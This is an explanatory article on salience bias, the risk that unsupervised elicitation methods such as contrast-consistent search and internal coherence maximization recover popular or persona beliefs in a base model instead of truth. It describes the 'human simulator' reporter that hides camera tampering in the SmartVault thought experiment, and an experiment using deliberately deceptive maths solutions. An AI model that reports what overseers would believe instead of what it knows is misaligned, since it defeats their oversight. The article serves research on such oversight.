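# Salience bias when eliciting values and beliefs from pretrained models

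## Eliciting a concept from a pretrained model

Salience bias is the tendency of some elicitation methods to recover the concept that stands out most inside a language model instead of the one the developer wanted. Elicitation means getting a model to apply a concept or skill it already has, rather than teaching it a new one. Researchers often apply these methods to a base model, which has been trained only to predict text and not to act as an assistant. Such a model has learned a good deal about what is true, but also about what most people think, what a particular kind of author would write, and what readers tend to approve of. A developer who wants truth and has no trustworthy answer key can only hope that the method recovers truth rather than one of these other concepts.

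### What a text predictor represents and does not output

A base model's output is a guess at how a text continues, and people write plenty of false things. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, pointed out that imitating human text can teach a model to output common misconceptions. The output also shifts with the persona, the character or kind of author whose beliefs and manner the model is reproducing. A model that outputs "the Earth orbits the Sun" will assert the opposite in the role of Aristotle, an example from Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*

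Neither fact shows that the correct answer is missing from the model. Tracking truth internally can help a model predict text, because false statements tend to occur together. An author who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a network that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) measured this clustering in news articles where annotators had judged whether each reported event happened. Of the mentions that annotators judged with certainty, 2.09% were false. Two mentions from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. The effect is modest and comes from one kind of text, but a model could use it to improve its predictions.

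They then built a toy world to see what a network does with such a pattern. Each training example gives a subject and an attribute, then another subject and attribute (France's capital, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British). With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that works out from the opening pair whether the example is truthful can be more or less confident about the attribute still to come. When there are very many possible attributes, the saving in prediction loss approaches

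H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ),

which is largest when half the examples are truthful. Small networks trained on this data memorised the individual facts within a few steps. Over a longer stretch of training they also developed an internal signal that separates true examples from false ones.

In the toy world, the true attribute is the one that most often accompanies the subject in the training data. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the truth signal in real models similarly, as consistency with the majority of training examples. For capital cities, this rarely differs from what is actually true. But if most texts repeat a myth, a network might represent the myth as true, and if it had no other notion of truth, no elicitation method could recover the right answer. Salience bias is a different failure, in which the model has the concept the developer wants but the method returns another.

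### Activations, features and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, and these numbers are the model's activations. A feature is a property of the input that the activations encode, such as whether a film review is favourable. A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations and leaves the model itself unchanged. If φ(x) is the list of activations for a claim x, the usual linear probe computes

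p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b),

where θ is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. To fit a truth probe with labels, a researcher runs some hundreds of true and false claims through the model, records the activations at the last token of each, and adjusts θ and b until p is high for the true claims and low for the false ones.

Such probes are often more accurate than the model's own answers. Burns and colleagues found that probes trained with labels averaged 83.7% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% when they prompted the models and took the more likely answer. Some of that gap may arise because the probe learns from the labels what each task requires.

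Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made the comparison more carefully. They measured knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scores higher, using scores from the model's output probabilities and then from a probe. On about 1,700 questions, with 1,000 sampled answers to each, the probe's figure was 40% higher on average, ranging from 14% higher for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries. All three models were instruction-tuned, so these numbers are only a rough guide to base models.

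Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for a high probe score, which is not a belief in any full sense. They allow that truth probes may instead track a related property, such as how coherent or likely a statement is.

### Elicitation with labels and without

In supervised elicitation, the developer uses labeled examples of the task to fit a probe, fine-tune the model, or fill a prompt with worked cases. Unsupervised elicitation uses no human-provided labels for the task. The developer supplies the questions, usually a prompt that states the task, and a criterion that a good set of answers should meet. For example, contrast-consistent search (CCS) fits a probe that gives confident, opposite scores to a question answered "Yes" and the same question answered "No", while internal coherence maximization (ICM) searches for labels that the model can predict from one another. Easy-to-hard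 generalization falls between supervised and unsupervised elicitation. It trains on labels for an easier task in the hope that the result carries over to the harder one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) study it alongside unsupervised methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

The main reason to give up labels is that people make mistakes, and a model trained on their answers learns those mistakes. Similarly, when raters cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing one, training on their ratings rewards the convincing one. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) showed how serious this problem can be on a task where models are far better than people, which is to pick which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, is more likely to be the man's. Five annotators got 60% of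 the test pairs right, and only 53.8% of the examples intended for the prompt. ICM reached 80% with no labels, matching the result from labels taken from the bloggers' own statements of their gender.

Those statements made the experiment checkable. The cases that motivate the research are harder, because a question beyond human ability may have no reliable answer to check against, let alone to train on. Wen and colleagues argue that pretrained models already have rich representations of correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness, so developers should not need to teach them much and should instead elicit these representations.

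But labels also tell a method which concept the developer has in mind. Take them away and something else has to do that.

### A set of claims with three answer keys

Suppose a developer wants a base model to sort a long list of claims into true and false, so the intended concept is truth. A rival concept is any other concept that also sorts the list coherently and that a method could recover instead. Two rivals are enough for most purposes: what most people believe, and what one character believes. Suppose the character is a retired schoolteacher in a novel who thinks that old brains can't change, rejects the idea of learning styles, is sure that reversing letters is a telltale sign of dyslexia, and thinks the world gets poorer every year.

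| Claim | Truth | What most people believe | What the schoolteacher believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New connections can form in the brain in old age | True | True (91%) | False |
| People learn better when taught in their preferred learning style | False | True (93%) | False |
| A common sign of dyslexia is seeing letters backwards | False | True (76%) | True |
| The share of people in extreme poverty more than halved between 1997 and 2017 | True | False (9% chose the right answer) | False |

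The percentages for the claims about brains and learning come from *Dispelling the Myth* (Macdonald, Germine and colleagues, 2017), which surveyed 3,045 members of the American public. The respondents were online volunteers with at least some college education, so they represent "most people" imperfectly. The poverty figures come from Gapminder's *In the last 20 years, the proportion of the world’s population living*, where 60% of respondents thought the share of people living in poverty had almost doubled, when it had fallen from 29.5% to 9.1%.

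Popular belief is hard to label. The best-known brain myth, that people use only 10% of their brains, is missing from the table because survey estimates of how many people believe it vary widely. In Macdonald and colleagues' public sample, 36% endorsed it, whereas Live Science's *Busted! Most in US Believe Brain Disease Myths* reports a Harris poll of more than 2,000 Americans in which 65% agreed with a slightly different wording.

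Disagreement items are claims that the intended concept and a rival label differently. Truth and popular belief differ on the claims about learning styles, dyslexia and poverty, while truth and the schoolteacher differ on those about old brains, dyslexia and poverty. Most claims in an ordinary list, such as "Paris is the capital of France", get the same label from all three keys, so they can't show which key a method has found.

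Sturgeon and colleagues designed their test sets to address this difficulty. For each historical figure, they generated 120 false claims that the figure would have accepted and 120 false claims on matching topics that the figure would have rejected. Since all the claims are false, a change in the gap between the two groups' scores suggests an effect of the persona rather than of truth.

### The human simulator

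*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents an influential version of the concern about rivals of this sort. The report, from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, describes a thought experiment about the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. A predictor network takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. A search procedure then picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. If the predictor gets the footage right in such a case, its computation must contain information about the tampering.

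One remedy is to train a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can label the easy cases, where they are certain what happened, but at least two different reporters fit those labels. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the room into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude. They give identical answers in the easy cases, so their training loss is identical. When the diamond is gone but tampering hides this from any onlooker, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes.

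Christiano and colleagues then tried richer training data. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then supplies the labels, since the operator knows about tricks that an observer would miss. This rules out a reporter that copies the observer, but not one that reasons about the footage as well as any human could. That reporter would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

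The report shows that the bad reporter is possible. It does not address how often training would produce it, because under the report's method a single coherent counterexample, however unlikely, is enough to reject a strategy.

Removing the labels may not remove the problem, even though the labels create the human simulator's advantage in the SmartVault story. A base model learns to predict text that people wrote, and what people would say is about the most useful thing it could represent for that task. So the second answer key in the table, popular belief, is probably already represented in the model, and a method without labels could find it. Canavan and colleagues list "human beliefs" among the features that might be more salient than truth. The schoolteacher's key poses the same problem, because predicting text also involves reproducing particular characters.

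### The argument in four steps

Salience means how prominent a concept is to the model on a given dataset and prompt. With that term the concern becomes an argument:

1. Several concepts satisfy the criterion that the unsupervised method uses.
2. Of those concepts, the method returns the most salient.
3. Popular beliefs, or the beliefs of a persona, are sometimes more salient than the intended concept.
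4. So the method sometimes returns those beliefs instead, and nobody sees it happen.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary yes-or-no features can satisfy the CCS criterion. They concluded from experiments that existing methods pick up whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. They also hypothesized that later methods would have the same problem, with a simulated character's knowledge being taken for the model's own.

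The table shows why several concepts might fit. No column marks both a claim and its negation as true, so checking for that kind of consistency cannot choose between the columns. A defender of unsupervised methods would have to find a criterion that only the truth column meets.

The claim that the method returns the most salient concept is true by definition, and predicts nothing, if "most salient" just means "whichever concept the method returned". Testing the claim requires a measure of salience that doesn't depend on the method's result. The claim could also turn out to be wrong, for example if a method returns a blend of concepts, or a different concept from each random starting point.

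The argument depends mainly on popular and persona beliefs being more salient in practice, and there is evidence against this. Burns and colleagues found that directions correlated with truth are often easy to locate, sometimes from very few unlabelled examples, and they call truth a salient feature. However, their datasets included film reviews, news topics and everyday common sense, where popular opinion and the correct answer seldom differ. On these datasets, we would expect high accuracy whether the method had found truth or what people generally think.

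That is also why the failure could go unnoticed. Suppose truth and popular belief disagree on 50 claims in a list of 1,000. A method that always returned popular belief would score 95% against the true labels. A developer who checked 20 claims at random would expect to find one disagreement item, and might label it incorrectly. In the survey by Macdonald and colleagues, 59% of educators endorsed the claim about dyslexia and backwards letters, as did half of the respondents who had taken many neuroscience courses. A reviewer from either group could easily have marked the method's mistake as correct.

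## How methods without labels choose a concept

The argument's first premise is that several concepts satisfy the criterion an unsupervised method uses. Whether this is true depends on the criterion. There is a short proof that it is true for CCS. ICM scores whole sets of labels and gives different concepts different scores, so the question for ICM is whether truth scores highest.

### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

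CCS starts from a list of yes-or-no questions. For each question q, the researcher writes a contrast pair, x⁺ (the question followed by "Yes") and x⁻ (the question followed by "No"). They run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

These activations differ for two reasons: the texts have different last words, and one text is true while the other is false. Burns and colleagues wanted only the difference in truth, so they subtracted the average activation for each ending:

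φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺

φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean activations over all texts that end in "Yes" and "No", respectively. The normalisation also rescales the activations, which matters less. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes this normalisation as removing the most salient difference between the halves of a pair, but the next most salient difference may not be knowledge.

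Normalisation can also remove some of the truth signal. Suppose one direction in the activations reads +1 for every true text and −1 for every false one. If "Yes" is the right answer to half the questions, the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts both have a mean of zero along that direction, and subtracting the means changes nothing. If "Yes" is right 90% of the time, the means are +0.8 and −0.8. After subtraction, the two halves of a typical pair differ by only 0.4 along the truth direction, down from 2. Burns and colleagues used balanced datasets throughout. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* argues that CCS might therefore depend on the balance of true answers, and reports that unbalanced data impair it. A developer without labels can't easily check the balance.

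Next comes the probe, which has the usual linear form p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b). With no labels to fit, CCS adjusts θ and b to make two penalties small:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet that condition but be useless. The confidence loss rules out this probe because it is zero only when at least one of the outputs is 0. A probe that always outputs 0 would also have zero confidence loss, so CCS needs both terms. A probe that outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" has a consistency loss of 0.01 and a confidence loss of 0.04. The full loss, L_CCS, is the sum of the two, averaged over all the questions.

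To answer a question, the trained probe combines its two outputs:

p̃(q) = ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

A value above 0.5 counts as one answer and a value below 0.5 as the other. The loss doesn't determine which side means "Yes", so Burns and colleagues tried both readings and reported the more accurate one. They also suggested a way to decide without labels. If two claims fall on opposite sides, one of them is false, so the claim that both are true is also false. The false side is the one that this combined claim falls on. This method would work equally well for any rival concept that follows the logical rule for "and".

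Burns and colleagues trained each probe from ten random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss. These probes averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, about four points above prompting and more than twelve points below a probe trained with labels.

### Why any yes-or-no feature reaches zero loss

Burns and colleagues motivated CCS by arguing that few features other than truth would be consistent across negation. Theorem 1 of Farquhar and colleagues contradicts this, and its proof takes only a few lines.

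Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. It could be the correct answer, the popular answer, the schoolteacher's answer, or the result of a coin toss. Take the probe that outputs p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). Then:

1. The consistency loss is [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0.
2. The confidence loss is min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}². Since h(q) is either 0 or 1, one of these two numbers is 0, and so is the loss.
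3. The total is therefore zero for every question. Both losses are squares, so no probe can do better.
4. The probe's answer is ½[h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))] = h(q), exactly the feature we started with.

Consider the question of whether people learn better when taught in their preferred style. A probe for popular belief gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No", while a probe for truth gives 0 to "Yes" and 1 to "No". Both have zero loss. (A real probe can only get very close to zero, because σ never outputs exactly 0 or 1, but this applies to truth as much as to any rival.)

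Theorem 2 extends the result to imperfect probes. For any probe p and any set of yes-or-no answers g, there is another probe p′ that has the same loss as p and gives the answers g. The construction is

p′(x) = p(x) ⊕ [f(q) ⊕ g(q)], where a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a

and f(q) is the answer that p gives. Where p already agrees with g, the bracket equals 0 and p′ is the same as p. Where they disagree, the bracket equals 1 and p′ replaces both outputs by one minus their old values, which reverses the answer. The consistency loss stays the same because it depends only on how far the sum of the two outputs is from 1.

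For the confidence loss to stay the same too, Farquhar and colleagues had to correct a bias in the original, which looks for outputs near 0 and ignores outputs near 1. Under the original loss, a probe that can only output a constant does best at 0.4 instead of being indifferent between 0.4 and 0.6. Their version is

min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}².

So if CCS reaches a loss of 0.05 on real data, we can't infer that the probe has found truth, because a probe with the same loss exists for every other way of answering the questions.

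### Which probe training finds

The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that training finds them or even that a linear probe can express them. A linear probe can return popular belief on new questions only if the activations carry that belief in a form the probe can read, and it cannot predict new coin tosses. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge these limits and attribute the outcome to inductive biases, meaning whatever in the model, the prompt and the training procedure favours one solution over another. Those biases could favour truth. The theorems only rule out using the form of the loss to argue that they do.

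One such influence is the random starting point, which a different algorithm can remove. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) rewrites CCS as an eigenproblem, a standard kind of matrix problem with an exact solution. This version performed similarly to CCS and was not sensitive to the starting point, but a method that gives the same answer every time can still find the wrong concept.

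Burns and colleagues have some evidence that training finds more than an arbitrary feature. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. The other tasks included news topics and reading comprehension, so the probe is unlikely to have learned just a quirk of product reviews. However, a probe that tracked what most people believe would transfer just as well on these datasets.

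### The top principal component

Burns and colleagues also tried a method with no consistency or confidence loss. For each question, take the difference between the normalised activations,

dᵢ = φ̃(xᵢ⁺) − φ̃(xᵢ⁻),

and find the direction v, of length 1, that makes Σ(v · dᵢ)² as large as possible. This is the top principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. Questions with v · dᵢ above zero get one answer and the rest get the other.

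If we measure salience by variance, this method returns the most salient feature by construction. Its average accuracy was 70.1%, about a point below CCS. The losses meant to capture the structure of truth seem to add little once the researcher has built and normalised the contrast pairs.

Farquhar and colleagues then compared the two methods question by question. If two methods have accuracies a and b and make their mistakes independently, we should expect them to agree on a share

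ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

of the questions, which is 68% if both are 80% accurate. CCS and the top principal component agreed more often than this formula predicts in every case. Farquhar and colleagues see this as a sign that the consistency condition does little, and suggest that their results may therefore apply to future methods with other motivations. It is hard to go that far, since both methods work on the same normalised pairs and would probably find the same questions difficult. ICM uses neither the pairs nor the activations.

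### The "Banana/Shed" experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested what training does when a strong rival concept is present by adding one to a set of film reviews. They built a contrast pair from each review, with one text calling it positive and the other calling it negative. For a random half of the reviews, they added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts, and for the other half they added "Shed". They ran the texts through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and trained CCS from 50 random starting points. They also tried the top principal component and k-means, which sorts the differences dᵢ into two clusters.

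All three methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but adding the words reduced accuracy to 50%, the level of chance. The top principal component and k-means instead separated reviews containing "Banana" from those containing "Shed" with high accuracy. CCS results split into two groups depending on the starting point, and many probes identified the added word every time.

It is a little surprising that this works, because both texts in a pair end in the same word, and anything the word adds equally to both should largely cancel when we take the difference. Since the methods did recover the word, its effect on the activations must have depended on whether "positive" or "negative" came before it. So the planted feature they found was probably a combination of the word and the answer.

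The effect varied across models and datasets. Chinchilla's results on questions about a passage were similar to those on film reviews. When the task was to identify a text's topic, the top principal component and k-means still identified it accurately, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the distracting word. T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, was less affected by the distraction, although some CCS probes still learned it. On the topic task with T5-11B, which has no such tuning, every unsupervised method performed near chance, but a probe trained with labels succeeded, so the activations did contain the topic.

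Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that no real dataset is likely to contain such a drastic feature, and their experiments with a character called Alice use a more natural one. "Banana/Shed" shows that these methods can return something unrelated to the question even when the intended concept is available. It provides little evidence about how often they would return popular belief instead of truth in an ordinary dataset.

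### How ICM scores a set of labels

ICM works with the model's output probabilities. Let D be a set of claims xᵢ with labels yᵢ, each "True" or "False". The main part of the score is mutual predictability:

P(D) = Σᵢ log P_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ, D without (xᵢ, yᵢ))

Each term is the log of the probability that the model θ gives to one claim's label when the prompt contains that claim without its label and all the other claims with theirs. The sum of these terms over all claims is never above zero, and it is closest to zero when the model can confidently infer each label from the rest. Wen and colleagues reason that this will happen when all the labels express a single concept.

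It will also happen if every label is "True". The second part of the score guards against this by counting contradictions:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

where c is 1 if two labels contradict each other and 0 otherwise. The rules are simple. Two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be correct, and if response A is better than response B then B can't be better than A. When Wen and colleagues removed this check on a task that compares pairs of responses, ICM almost always collapsed to giving every example the same label.

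The full score is

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D),

where α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many labels.

There are far too many possible sets of labels to score them all, so ICM searches:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and resolve any contradictions.
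2. Pick an example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples with a logical link to labelled ones get extra weight.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent options for the pair and keep the one with the best score.
4. Compute Δ, the new U minus the old U. If Δ is positive, keep the change. Otherwise, keep it with probability exp(Δ/T).

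T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on, an idea borrowed from simulated annealing:

T = max(T_min, T₀ / (1 + β log n))

Here n is the step number, T₀ = 10, β = 0.99 and T_min = 0.01. A change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and a 2% chance at the thousandth. The search can therefore escape a poor set of labels early on, while later it mostly accepts improvements. It is also fairly robust to bad starting labels. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy dropped only moderately when all the initial labels were wrong.

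### An example with invented numbers

Adding "Paris is the capital of France" and "The Sun is larger than the Moon" to the four claims from the earlier table gives six claims. One set of labels follows the truth and another follows popular belief, and the two sets differ on three claims. No two claims are competing answers to the same question, so neither set contains a contradiction.

Suppose the model predicts each label from the other five with probability 0.9 under popular belief and 0.8 under truth. These probabilities are invented, and the logs are natural.

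| Set of labels | Probability of each label | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular belief | 0.9 | 6 × log 0.9 = −0.63 | 0 | −31.6 |
| Truth | 0.8 | 6 × log 0.8 = −1.34 | 0 | −66.9 |

Popular belief gets the higher score, so a search that finds the maximum will return it. If the two probabilities were swapped, truth would score higher. Unlike CCS, ICM does distinguish between concepts, so the first premise is false for ICM if "satisfies the criterion" means "reaches the best possible score". A weaker premise still holds, namely that several concepts can score well and the formula does not guarantee that truth will score best. The ranking depends on how predictable each concept's labels are to the model, given the prompt and the particular claims.

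Wen and colleagues built a case where ICM was bound to miss the intended concept. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun", and always labeled that poem the better one. The prompt only asked which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, and Wen and colleagues explain that a preference for the sun isn't part of the model's concept of poem quality. But the intended labels follow a simple rule, so a large model might well have been able to predict them from one another. If so, either some other set of labels scored higher or the search never reached the intended set.

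### What ICM's benchmark results show

On tasks with established answers, ICM does very well. Wen and colleagues report these results for Llama models fine-tuned on different sets of labels:

| Source of the training labels | Checking solutions to maths problems (GSM8K) | Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) |
|---|---|---|
| ICM | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| Benchmark's correct labels | 78.1% | Not reported |
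| Human annotators | Not reported | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 65.2% |

CCS probes reached 67% and 53% on the same two tasks. ICM roughly matched correct labels on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as it had on the blogger task. Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to train a chat assistant.

Wen and colleagues took correct labels and flipped some at random until their accuracy was the same as that of ICM's labels. The randomly damaged labels worked substantially less well than ICM's as examples in a prompt. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task, which is useful if that understanding is what the developer wants. The result also suggests that ICM's mistakes follow a pattern the model recognises, and such mistakes don't average out as random ones can. ICM can also choose labels that follow a pattern other than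 truth. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found that ICM's labels matched correct ones for the values of many different personas.

### Simpler methods come close

In a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues asked which parts of ICM produce these results. They tested simple methods that use some of its ingredients but never compute mutual predictability:

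- **Random examples.** Fill the prompt with worked cases whose labels are random. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of using correctly labelled examples. On GSM8K, four random examples improved accuracy by about 10 points over none, but it levelled off at around 61%, compared with 68% for correct examples.
- **Enforced consistency.** Have the model label each item with no examples, then correct the contradictions by trusting its most confident answer. Fine-tuning on the result almost matched fine-tuning on correct labels for both Alpaca and GSM8K, though not for TruthfulQA.
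- **Bootstrapping.** Use the model's answers from one round as the examples for the next. On GSM8K, it took at least two rounds to get much of an improvement.

If random labels can do nearly as well as correct ones on a dataset, then the model is mainly learning from the examples what the task looks like, and the prompt has already determined which concept it will apply. High accuracy there is little evidence of how ICM would choose between two plausible competing concepts. Similarly, Shrivastava and colleagues don't expect their own methods to work where some human beliefs are wrong but consistent and salient. Their datasets had roughly balanced labels, objective answers and no common feature more salient than the truth.

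With more than ten times as much training data, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by about 10 points, but most of the simple methods didn't improve and some fell to nearly chance. The team didn't test ICM at that scale.

They had trouble getting ICM to work. With the official code, the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before ICM had labelled all 256 examples. On the blogger task, accuracy peaked at around 65% and gradually declined to 60%. Wen's team confirmed that these were the settings used for the published results, and other researchers described similar problems. However, one of Wen's co-authors had replicated the original findings on a different model with separately written code.

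A developer with correct labels could stop the search when accuracy peaks, but that developer wouldn't need ICM. The collapse in accuracy may also mean that some wrong sets of labels score better than the right ones, since the search mostly accepts changes that increase U. A fault in the search could produce the same pattern, and we can't tell which happened from the accuracy curves alone.

ICM is also slow, because each step must recompute the predictability of every label assigned so far. ICM took hours to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end GPUs, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

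### Coherence as a form of regularisation

Why should making a model's answers agree with one another make them more accurate? Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory that covers ICM, bootstrapping and debate between copies of a model. Let π be a complete set of answers, one for each question. Its coherence is

χ(π) = Σₙ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1).

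ICM's mutual predictability is similar to χ(π), but it conditions each answer on all the others, not just the earlier ones. If the model's probabilities are consistent enough that the order of the questions doesn't matter, χ(π) is the log of the probability of the whole set of answers. Then −χ(π) is the number of bits needed to write the set down in the most efficient code based on the model, so more coherent sets take fewer bits.

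In the paper's example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Everyone else splits evenly between mustard and some other sauce for burgers, and independently between ketchup and some other sauce for fries. Mayonnaise is the least popular choice for each food, at 30% against 35% for each alternative. But "mayonnaise on both" is the most coherent pair of answers, because it has a probability of 30%, while each of the four combinations without mayonnaise has 17.5% and nobody puts mayonnaise on only one of the foods. Similarly, a set of true answers could be the most coherent overall even if a myth is the most likely answer to some of the questions, but so could the beliefs of one unusual but very predictable persona.

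Regularisation means penalising complicated hypotheses so that a learner doesn't fit the quirks of a small sample. Given N labelled examples, Qiu and colleagues consider choosing the π that maximises

α_train(π) − √{[−2 log₂ P(π) + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)] / 2N},

where α_train(π) is the share of the labelled examples that π gets right, P(π) is the prior probability of π, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Sets of answers that are improbable under the prior get a larger penalty. If the prior comes from a pretrained model, this amounts to penalising incoherence.

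Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the accuracy of the chosen answers when δ is very small. The bound is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that generated the correct answers. They conclude that a pretrained model is the natural prior, since it has learned from the largest available sample. They add that maximising a lower bound doesn't make a method the best in practice, and that they haven't compared it directly with other regularisers.

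Two gaps separate this theorem from the case of a developer with no labels. First, the penalty has N in the denominator, so the guarantee disappears without labelled examples. Qiu and colleagues conjecture, with a heuristic argument, that pretraining data can serve as the labelled examples. Second, a pretrained model approximates the distribution of text that people write, which is a good substitute for the distribution of correct answers only where people mostly write what is correct.

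Qiu and colleagues address the second gap by requiring the prior to be "substantially truthful", meaning that the true set of answers must be more coherent than the average set drawn from the prior. The model can still be wrong on individual questions. They warn that if this condition fails, the method may settle on answers that are coherent but false.

The method can return popular belief even when the condition holds, because the condition only requires truth to be more coherent than average, while the method looks for the most coherent set. Suppose the prior over the 64 possible sets of labels for the six claims gives probability 0.5 to popular belief and 0.3 to truth, and splits the remaining 0.2 evenly among the other 62. Truth then takes 1.7 bits to describe, and the average set drawn from this prior takes 2.7 bits, so the condition holds. But the method returns popular belief, which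 takes only 1 bit.

Qiu and colleagues respond to the worry about conspiracy theories by arguing that most false but coherent belief systems contradict the pretraining data and so start with low coherence. This seems right for fringe theories but is less reassuring about misconceptions that most people share.

Their experiments are preliminary and give some support to both sides. In one, GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions and deliberately wrong but convincing ones to groups of related maths problems. A very small model (0.6 billion parameters) gave higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it scored them one at a time, but a measure of how much the solutions in a group helped to predict each other favoured the honest ones. This result doesn't show whether the measure would also favour correct solutions over sincere, widely shared mistakes.

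In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve science questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job. They then repeatedly resampled each answer in light of the others, over 2,048 rounds. The science answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, even though there were three times as many science answers. An explanation of photosynthesis ended up celebrating "biochemical becoming". The researchers describe this set-up as lightly cherry-picked, and two others showed the same tendency less consistently. They measured the style of the answers, not their correctness.

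## What it means for a concept to be salient

A measure of salience gives a concept a numerical score for a particular model, dataset and prompt. The concept is a rule h that assigns each item x a label h(x), such as "true" or "most people believe this". Researchers have used four kinds of measure: how much of the variance in the activations the concept accounts for, how accurately a probe can recover it, how well the model can predict its labels from one another, and how few examples are needed to elicit it. A concept can score high on one measure and low on another.

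### Share of variance

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* defines a salient feature as a direction along which the data have high variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, give a formula that turns this idea into a score for a concept. Predict the activations from the label alone, and see how much of their spread the prediction accounts for:

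R² = 1 − E‖W h(x) − φ(x)‖² / E‖φ(x)‖²

Here φ(x) is the list of activations with the average subtracted, W is the best linear prediction, and E is the mean over the dataset. If R² is 0.3, the label accounts for 30% of the variance.

There is some reason to expect CCS to favour high-variance features. Take a direction v, and let a and b be the positions of the two halves of a contrast pair along it. Normalisation makes the averages of a and b zero, so the variance of their difference is

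Var(a − b) = E(a²) + E(b²) − 2E(ab).

The first two terms are large when both halves lie far from zero, which lets a probe give confident outputs. The last term adds to the variance when the halves lie on opposite sides of zero, which the consistency loss rewards.

But variance is a poor guide to what a network can do. Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether four other inputs had an odd sum. The networks learned both perfectly. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that an easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output and a hard one for about 5%. The network computes its outputs for both features linearly from that layer, so a linear probe could recover both.

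The order of learning explains only part of this gap. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. A network can also compute the hard feature in several ways, which spreads that feature's variance over more directions.

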